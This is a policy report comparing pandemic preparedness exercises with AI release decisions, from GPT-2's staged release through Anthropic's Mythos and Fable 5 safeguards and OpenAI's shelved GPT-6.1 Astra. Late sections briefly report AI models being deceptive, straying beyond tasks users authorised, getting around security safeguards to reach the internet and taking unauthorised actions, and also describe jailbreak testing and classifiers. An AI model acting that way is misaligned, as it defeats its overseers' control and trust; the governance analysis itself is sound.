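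These rules closely match what went wrong. No one was made responsible for the actions from Exercise Alice, Public Health England took nearly nine months to sign off the Cygnus report, and the public waited about four years to read it. Because the rules set a deadline for publishing an action plan but not for carrying it out, Hallett also asks governments to report to their legislatures at least every three years on what they have done.

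Exercise Pegasus was the first large test of the new approach. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) calls it the largest simulation of a pandemic in the country's history, with every government department taking part. The main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. It corrected two of the faults in Cygnus. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records that the fictional disease was a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. Participants also worked through the disease's emergence and containment before moving on to limiting the damage.

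Publication has been slower. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, so a three-month deadline would have expired in early February 2026. A minister explained that the government would wait for a fourth phase, on recovery, and publish a single report on all four (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025). In January 2026 another minister told the House of Lords that the recovery phase would take place that summer and the report would follow in the winter (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). The full report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. If the three months are counted from the summer, it might be only slightly late, but the government can postpone its own deadline by adding phases to the exercise.

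In March 2026 the health department (DHSC) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which used early findings from Pegasus. According to National Health Executive, a trade publication, the government promises in it a draft bill for pandemics of any kind, stronger services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment. These measures are much closer to what the country lacked in 2020 than the work plan that followed Cygnus. But until the full report appears, nobody outside government can tell which of the faults Pegasus exposed are missing from the strategy.

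## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI explained its reasoning at each step of the GPT-2 release, whereas the public waited about four years for the report on Exercise Cygnus. An outsider, Shevlane, also soon began interviewing the people involved. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. Readers can use OpenAI's explanations and the thesis to follow each finding and ask whether it affected the next decision.

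### The decision to hold back

OpenAI developed GPT-2 during 2018, and its staff were unsure how worried to be about it. Some people urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the new year, a senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Brexit and was startled by how good it had become. In January 2019, Google researchers listed realistic long articles among the exciting possible uses of a related model. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to publish as usual, and they wanted OpenAI to raise the risks first.

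Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI held the model back partly to prevent misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". He expected AI progress to accelerate, and he thought that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important. This is the clearest evidence that people inside OpenAI saw the release as practice. Cameron was looking back from 2020 and may have remembered a clearer plan than the company had, but a second member of the policy team also recalled that the decision was partly symbolic.

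On 14 February, OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version of GPT-2, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Its announcement called this decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI hoped to prompt the kind of debate that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long had about publishing work that others could misuse, but it did not propose a rule for other developers. The norm it wanted to start was closer to considering the risks before publishing than to withholding work. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but withholding it would limit who could publish a copy at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

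CSET's review of 2019 described publication norms as the most attention-grabbing discussion in AI governance that year, and traced the discussion to GPT-2. OpenAI was still designing the release process as it carried it out. In its February announcement, it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and it did not call the process a "staged release" until May, when it published the second version.

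### The four steps

| Date in 2019 | Version published | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions might produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first version but much less risky than the largest, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible", and research on persuasion called for more caution |
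| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the previous version, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

In May, OpenAI listed seven factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each version, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others might publish a copy, but it attached no thresholds to them. In August, it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the largest version within a few months, but again did not say what kind of finding would be bad enough. Without thresholds, OpenAI could interpret almost any result as support for the decision it was already inclined to make.

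### What OpenAI learned between steps

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University tested how convincing the model was. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected some of the model's better articles, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI announced a version twice as large as the last one and wrote in the same post that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

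The Cornell team later compared the credibility of the three larger versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. In November, OpenAI said that the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version. This is the clearest case of a finding that influenced a decision. However, the score had risen more than three times as much (0.65 points) between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI had published the 774-million version in August. The study also depended little on the public releases, because OpenAI had given its partners private access to the full-size model.

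A second partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied deliberate misuse. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. Despite this reason for caution, OpenAI published the largest version. The decision was defensible, since an extremist group could already have fine-tuned the 774-million version. The finding was therefore most useful before August, while OpenAI could still have kept that version private.

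OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest version of GPT-2. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts a detector flags can be human if machine-written posts are rare. If a website received a million posts and a machine wrote 10,000 of them, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones, raising that share to 91%. OpenAI had said in August that a usable system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

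OpenAI treated the detectors' limits as a reason to publish the largest version, because detectors worked better when researchers trained them on the output of larger models. The same limits could also be a reason to keep that version private until detectors improved. OpenAI's argument has some merit, but it had already supplied much of that training material without releasing the weights. In May it had published sample texts from all four versions, about 250,000 for each version and setting. These samples covered only a couple of methods of generating text, though, and detectors were more reliable when trained on many.

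By November, OpenAI had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It called this "no strong evidence of misuse" and admitted that it could not know about every threat. The finding is also weak because OpenAI could not monitor people who downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own computers, and because only a few outside research groups had the version that worried OpenAI most for most of the nine months. Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about release.

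The progress of other developers seems to have influenced OpenAI more consistently than any of the studies. In May, OpenAI cited the number of groups that could train a similar model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the final release. Larger models were publicly available by then, so OpenAI could have done little if the Cornell readers had given the largest version an alarming score of 9 in November.

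### Agreements, monitoring and contact

The model-sharing agreements were the most complete part of the rehearsal. OpenAI had to choose partners, negotiate terms and trust outsiders with an unpublished model, as the developer of a dangerous model would also have to do. The four groups covered a sensible range of questions. Besides the Cornell and Middlebury teams, the University of Oregon studied bias and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuned versions were harder to detect. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that computer scientists can help with detection but have little idea how a model might be used to topple a government, so the company also wanted experts on disinformation.

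Four groups could do only a fraction of the work, and everyone else had to wait for the public versions. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, recalled that OpenAI offered his team a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version, without the weights or any way to change how it generated text. His team wanted to study how to defend against machine-written news and could not do so on those terms, so they trained their own model, Grover, between April and late May. Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, and readers trusted its propaganda more than similar articles written by people.

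Staff got much less practice at monitoring. They looked for signs of misuse but found no actual cases, so they never had to confirm one, warn a victim or postpone a release.

Contact between developers revealed the kind of mundane problem that good exercises find. OpenAI reported that it often did not know whom to approach at another company about an unpublished model or what procedure to follow, and that such talks required both sides to speak candidly about secret systems. Two graduate students at Brown University who were replicating the largest version of GPT-2 emailed some of its creators for technical advice and got no reply. In an exercise, an email like that would have been a scripted event, or "inject", and an observer would have noted that nobody passed it to the policy team.

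### A tabletop exercise over dinner

In early March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner that was, in effect, a small tabletop exercise. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe it in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a new system's paper, code, training data and trained model. The imaginary breakthroughs included realistic video, conversation and software that finds security flaws automatically. A working group of the Partnership later repeated the simulation.

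The discussion covered ideas that OpenAI could not test with GPT-2. Several guests thought it easier to prevent harm when choosing and designing a project than after finishing it, when OpenAI could only choose among release plans. Others pointed out that a delay would probably last months or a few years at most, so a company should decide in advance who would use that time to build defences. Automated bug-finding was also a much better stand-in than fake-news generation for Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic restricted in 2026.

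A short survey of 20 researchers afterwards found three camps. One favoured openness in almost every case, another thought review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions on research should follow common standards across the field, not rules set by each organisation. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and the guests had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so opinion in the wider field may have been less favourable to review.

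One guest had recently designed a major laboratory's process for reviewing papers before publication. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that this guest left keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. This was only an intention, but the guest had the authority to act on it. In June, OpenAI and the Partnership began a formal collaboration on questions that researchers should ask before publishing. It was still under way in November, as a project on responsible publication norms for machine learning.

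### Whether the norm bound anyone else

OpenAI could delay the spread of the technology only if others who could build it also held back, and several did. Hugging Face, a company known for publishing its models, said in May that it would not release a larger version until OpenAI had. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. NVIDIA withheld the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

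Few of them seem to have acted out of fear of the technology. AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but deferred to colleagues who had thought hard about it. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed. In a way this is better evidence of a norm than agreement would have been, because people were meeting an expectation they did not fully share. But the norm was easy to follow. OpenAI was likely to publish within months anyway, and Cameron said that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press. NVIDIA also published the code for training such a model, which helped it sell chips.

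Zellers's team kept the largest Grover model off the internet until September, but published the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked for them by email. Zellers checked who they were by searching for their names on Google.

Others ignored OpenAI's timetable. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its third version, the Brown students put a model with 1.5 billion parameters online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Google had given them computing time worth about $500,000, most of which they spent on versions they did not use. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have built the model for less than $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google wanted research papers to show off its chips, and that its staff had asked the students to publish quietly. In September, the software company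 Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. Its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI but not OpenAI's policy team.

Shevlane judges the staged release a "partial success", because about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2. He also thinks that giving so few people access helped undermine the release. The Brown students and Zellers first wanted to study OpenAI's model, and built their own when they could not get it. Greater Manchester's fire service left its control room out of exercises and so learned little about working with it. OpenAI likewise left out people whose cooperation it needed, and they were able to end the exercise by building their own models.

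Company researchers held back more often than university researchers. Shevlane attributes this partly to managers' power to block a paper and partly to companies' policy, legal and public relations staff. A professor has no comparable power over students, and academic careers depend on publishing quickly. A norm that works among a few large companies may therefore fail as soon as a university group can afford the same experiment.

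#### Connor Leahy's decision

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, provided the best test of whether the norm bound an outsider. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project, using computing power from Google that he valued at around $43,000. OpenAI's secrecy had attracted him. He told Shevlane that the secrecy gave the model a mystique, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary".

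Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, and two of the model's creators talked to Leahy for about an hour. They told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation, and he came away impressed by their openness but still inclined to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. Shlegeris conceded that the direct effects of publishing would probably not be very bad, but argued that it mattered more for researchers to get used to giving one another time before somebody built a really dangerous system. Leahy changed his mind at once. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes his essays at length, records that he still stood by most of his earlier views about GPT-2 itself.

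Leahy's decision shows that the argument for rehearsal could persuade someone when the argument from danger had failed. He did not want to become known as the first researcher to break the norm. But he gave up little, because his copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published. Releasing it would have made no practical difference, and he later agreed with a commenter that his gesture was symbolic. Some commenters also suspected that he changed his mind because prominent people had taken him seriously.

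The method would also be hard to repeat. Leahy had publicly invited objections and read every reply, and staff at two organisations made time to call him. No developer can talk to everyone capable of copying a model, and the Brown students never had such a conversation.

### The criticism and the replies

Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating. When the third version came out, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had called the February decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. One critic joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was apparently dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model, described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of the previous model.

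These critics were right that the methods were familiar, but the quality of the writing was new, and that was what worried OpenAI. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on popular subjects. Shevlane sees a more general problem here. To justify a restriction, a developer has to show that its model can do something new and risky, and rivals will hear that as a claim to scientific credit. Honest warnings can therefore sound like advertising, especially when they come from a company.

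OpenAI may also have narrowed its attention because it needed to point to something new. Governments could use language models to sort and search people's messages, but existing models did this almost as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have prevented little. OpenAI concentrated on fake text, where a delay might make a difference. A developer that practises only on risks it can delay may pay too little attention to the others.

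A second complaint was that secrecy harmed research. Some researchers resented that journalists had tried the model before they could. Zellers argued that withholding the model was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers would have no defence ready when somebody built a stronger one. Grover partly supported him, since the same kind of model that wrote fake news was good at detecting it. Shevlane doubts that detection would have been enough. Websites would have to pay to scan everything their users wrote, and models might eventually write text that no detector could tell from a person's. Even so, he thinks OpenAI weakened its own case by letting so few outsiders help study the risks.

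Critics also called the delay futile. An assistant professor at New York University told a reporter that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. A comparable copy took six months to appear, even with Google's help, so he underestimated the time needed but was right that the results could be reproduced. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a blog post that makes a tentative case for publication, points out that OpenAI's real concern was that a larger model might do significant harm before the wider community had time to consider it. By that standard, a delay of several months had some value if people used the time.

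Supporters' arguments extended beyond GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied to the open letter that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that thinking about misuse before release was the only sustainable way to do AI research. Salesforce's researchers disagreed when they released their own model, arguing that scientists could not be expected to restrain themselves and that a model's social effects depended mostly on what others did with it. Shevlane finds this nearly circular, because they used researchers' lack of restraint to justify their own.

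### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI reopened the argument in its 2025 statement of principles. It described its handling of GPT-2 as practice for a sudden leap to AGI, and contrasted this with its current policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and learning from their use.

Brundage replied that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. Nolan reports that Brundage was more worried about the future than about the historical record. Brundage thought the statement implied that concerns were alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that view "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

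The documents from 2019 support Brundage on how the release worked. In May of that year, OpenAI said it staged the release so that people could study each version, discuss its effects and evaluate its impact before the next. This is very close to iterative deployment. The main difference is that OpenAI kept its strongest version back while the public tried weaker ones. Each side is partly right about the motive. Cameron's remarks show that staff were practising for more dangerous systems, as the 2025 statement says. But he reasoned from rapid progress over about five years, not from a sudden leap, so one can believe in steady progress and still see a point in rehearsal.

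The caution looks more "outsized" in hindsight than it did in early 2019, when people at OpenAI found the model's writing startling and the company said openly that it was unsure of its decision. By June 2024, anyone could train a model of that class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), which discusses an essay by Clark about the decision. Clark's lesson was that one can be right about what is coming and still be badly wrong about the timing. That is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker criticism of the rehearsal, which was supposed to come early, although a developer that is early too often will lose credibility.

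Brundage had helped write the 2019 announcement and was defending his own work, while OpenAI had products to release and an interest in making caution seem outdated. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that the company had not shown that its new standards were better than the old ones. He added that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, which might not be true of OpenAI's future systems.

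The dispute also suggests how quickly an organisation can lose the experience it gained from a rehearsal. Six years after the release, OpenAI described it as the product of a theory it had since given up. By then, at least five of the seven people credited with the February announcement had left, and three of them, Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, were at Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have retained more of the experience than OpenAI did.

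## Restricted releases and deliberate delays after GPT-2

In the first few years after GPT-2, the habit of holding models back weakened across the field. From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, only through an interface, so it could monitor customers and cut off their access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Outside testers had only about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received o1-preview nine days before its release that September. Other developers published their models' weights. Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2 to support the norm of restraint, co-founded EleutherAI, a group that began publishing open alternatives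 to GPT-3 in 2021. In 2023, Meta let the public download Llama 2.

Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted or delayed several models, some purely as a precaution and some partly as practice for more dangerous ones.

| Date | What the developer did | Stated reason | Precaution or drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards | It could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons | Both |
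| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | The model was very good at hacking | Precaution |
| April 2026 | Anthropic tried new safeguards on the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 | To prepare for a wide release of models like Mythos | Mainly drill |
| June 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 but sent risky requests to a weaker model | To prevent misuse of a model as strong as Mythos | Precaution |
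| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | It did poorly in alignment tests | Precaution |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment | Mainly precaution |
| November 2026 | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for some research | To try out a speed limit | Mainly drill |

### Safeguards that came early

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the protection a model needs to what the model can do. For example, the policy called for the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if a model could significantly help people with only basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

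In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on test tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for acting early. The company wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary, and it wanted a head start on the repeated revisions it expected to make. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that acting early let it develop and test the protections "before we needed them". Cameron had reasoned in much the same way at OpenAI in 2019, but Anthropic's staff were practising with safeguards they expected to keep.

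The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote rules on what to allow, generated examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and trained the classifiers on them. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, tricks of wording that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many questions. Before the launch, it put the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that did not need ASL-3 protection, and paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. This and other testing exposed a few that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes.

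The security work also exposed gaps. Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are very large files, so the limit slows a theft and gives staff time to notice it. To set the limit, Anthropic first had to work out how data was leaving those systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI had in 2019 by committing itself to a standard, ASL-3, which required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within acceptable risk. OpenAI had set no thresholds for the factors it weighed. But the outsiders who took part in Anthropic's process were mostly testers, biosecurity consultants and suppliers, who helped the company practise keeping weapons advice from users. Public-health agencies and police forces got no practice at responding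 if users obtained that advice anyway.

Anthropic's later *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls the scaling policy a "forcing function" that helped departments coordinate, and cites ASL-3 as an example. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's classifiers extended the company's earlier ones. This is direct evidence that work on a model that may not have been dangerous carried over, about a year later, to one that Anthropic believed was dangerous.

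In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development but kept its classifiers. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the new policy, concludes that the company had abandoned an experiment in voluntary self-government, although it grants that planning can be essential even when the plans are worthless. Staff had used the classifiers every day since May 2025, and removing them would have taken a deliberate decision. A commitment to pause requires no action until it applies, so a company gets no practice at keeping it.

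### What Project Glasswing exposed

Anthropic faced a harder decision with Claude Mythos Preview. It found that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

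Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April 2026 that the company did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic made this decision itself, though it was discussing the model with American officials. It did not cite GPT-2 or ASL-3 as a precedent.

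Outside tests suggest the danger was real. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated cyberattacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests. It also did best on two academic tests of how well models exploit flaws, although Anthropic had supported the development of both. Several of Anthropic's partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. But they also had free use of the model and a strong reason to look, so their figures don't show how much of the speedup came from Mythos itself.

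Anthropic restricted Mythos as a precaution, but the project also gave software maintainers practice handling a large number of real flaws, which GPT-2 could not. Anthropic's May update shows where the process slowed down. The company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
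|---|---|
| Mythos rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, were real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without fully checking them, because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported flaws. Anthropic said that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication and that it may have missed some quiet repairs, but it also called the low number a real problem. Several maintainers were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

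Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool that ran on the weaker Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source maintainers therefore seem to have lacked time more than information. British officials had a similar problem after Exercise Cygnus, when they could draft a bill fairly easily but could not expand social care.

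Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers, and it planned to continue scanning. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it probably understates how long the rest would take.

Anthropic tried to help them by donating $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and later sharing tools for sorting and reporting flaws. It was also much more open than the British government had been about Cygnus, promising a public report within 90 days and publishing its first results after 45. But these results count flaws found and fixed, and a flaw that nobody would have exploited counts as much as one that could have shut down a hospital. They therefore provide little evidence of whether attackers did less damage.

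The arrangements for sharing the model have lasted better than those for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. In October Anthropic moved the original members into a permanent programme that has three levels of access and also covers future models. OpenAI has set up a similar system for its own models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Giving defenders a head start may therefore be becoming a release norm, at least between these two companies, though both could have adopted the policy independently because they feared hacking.

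### A trial on a weaker model

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said it would test new safeguards against hacking on a less risky model before relying on them for one like Mythos. It released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, the following week. During training, staff had experimented with ways to make the model worse at hacking without weakening its other skills. The safeguards blocked requests that looked like prohibited or high-risk hacking, and security professionals with a legitimate reason could apply for an exemption. Anthropic wrote that lessons from real use would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos.

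This is the clearest example of a release drill since GPT-2, and in several ways it was a better drill than GPT-2. Anthropic knew which dangerous model it was preparing for because it had already built it. Fable 5 launched only about eight weeks later, so staff had little time to forget what they had learned or to leave. The drill also cost little, because Anthropic could sell Opus 4.7 throughout.

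But the most capable attackers may not bother with Opus 4.7, because getting past its safeguards gives them a model that is much worse at hacking than Mythos. Few successful attacks during such a trial would therefore be weak evidence that the same safeguards would hold up on a stronger model. The trial probably teaches a developer more about false alarms that annoy customers than about stopping attackers, because ordinary programmers will set off those alarms on either model.

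Fable 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic described it as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Selected defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

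One outside partner found that Fable 5 resisted harmful hacking requests better than any other model it tested, including Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The trial may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch. The company did not say which faults the release of Opus 4.7 had exposed, so outsiders cannot tell why the safeguards improved.

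Anthropic also questioned one of the assumptions behind ASL-3. In 2025 it blocked a narrow range of requests about biological weapons and worried mainly about people with basic training. By June 2026 it was no longer sure this was enough, because it had become concerned about well-funded groups and models could do more real laboratory science, so it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. This is double-loop learning, and it came from reassessing the threat. Running the narrower safeguards smoothly for a year would not have shown that they were too narrow.

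The company reported that outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak under its bounty scheme and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours does not rule out a jailbreak that takes testers 500 hours on average to find. If they were equally likely to succeed in any hour, they would still find nothing about 14% of the time (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person, which a criminal group might be willing to do.

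### Nineteen days without Fable

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the launch, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

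This was the only one of these cases in which someone outside the company made the main decision. Anthropic could comply quickly because the model ran on computers it controlled. But the shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Some American organisations got it back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic tested the reported technique on other models and found that all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had revealed no ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can easily repeat the test because the models are freely available. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless programming requests.

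The episode exposed a gap that Anthropic's practice with safeguards had not revealed. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so developers did not know which reports to treat as urgent and officials did not know when to step in. Anthropic had by then worked with American agencies on testing models for nearly two years, but the gap was still there. Similarly, the police, fire and ambulance services in Manchester knew one another well and had practised together, but that had not settled who would make a particular phone call.

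Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. The company began drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, promised the government earlier access to important models, and set up a team to watch around the clock for reported jailbreaks. A tabletop exercise about an invented jailbreak report might have shown the need for these measures without anyone losing access to the model.

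### OpenAI holds back a finished model

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will accept a large cost. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped plans to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

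Nobody outside OpenAI had to act for the decision to work. It needed internal tests, a standard for the results, and managers willing to enforce that standard against a product that was nearly ready to sell. An ordinary launch never requires that willingness. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its restraint delayed the company by roughly a month or two.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That scare is a more likely influence on the delay than GPT-2. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned the model's own behaviour, and the company had publicly moved away from the idea of practising through exaggerated caution the year before. Real scares seem to change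 institutions more than rehearsals do. South Korea, for example, built up its testing laboratories after MERS.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after the incidents that summer, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Such a condition is useful because it prevents managers from ending the effort merely when they tire of it.

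### Six weeks and fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic itself had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January.

The essay's other measure is closer to a drill. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said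 Anthropic's own wait could grow over time. WHO recommends a similar progression for a series of exercises.

None of this gains much time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate from the group's model is that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its other research continues, so staff will presumably start the run in January with better methods than they would have had in November.

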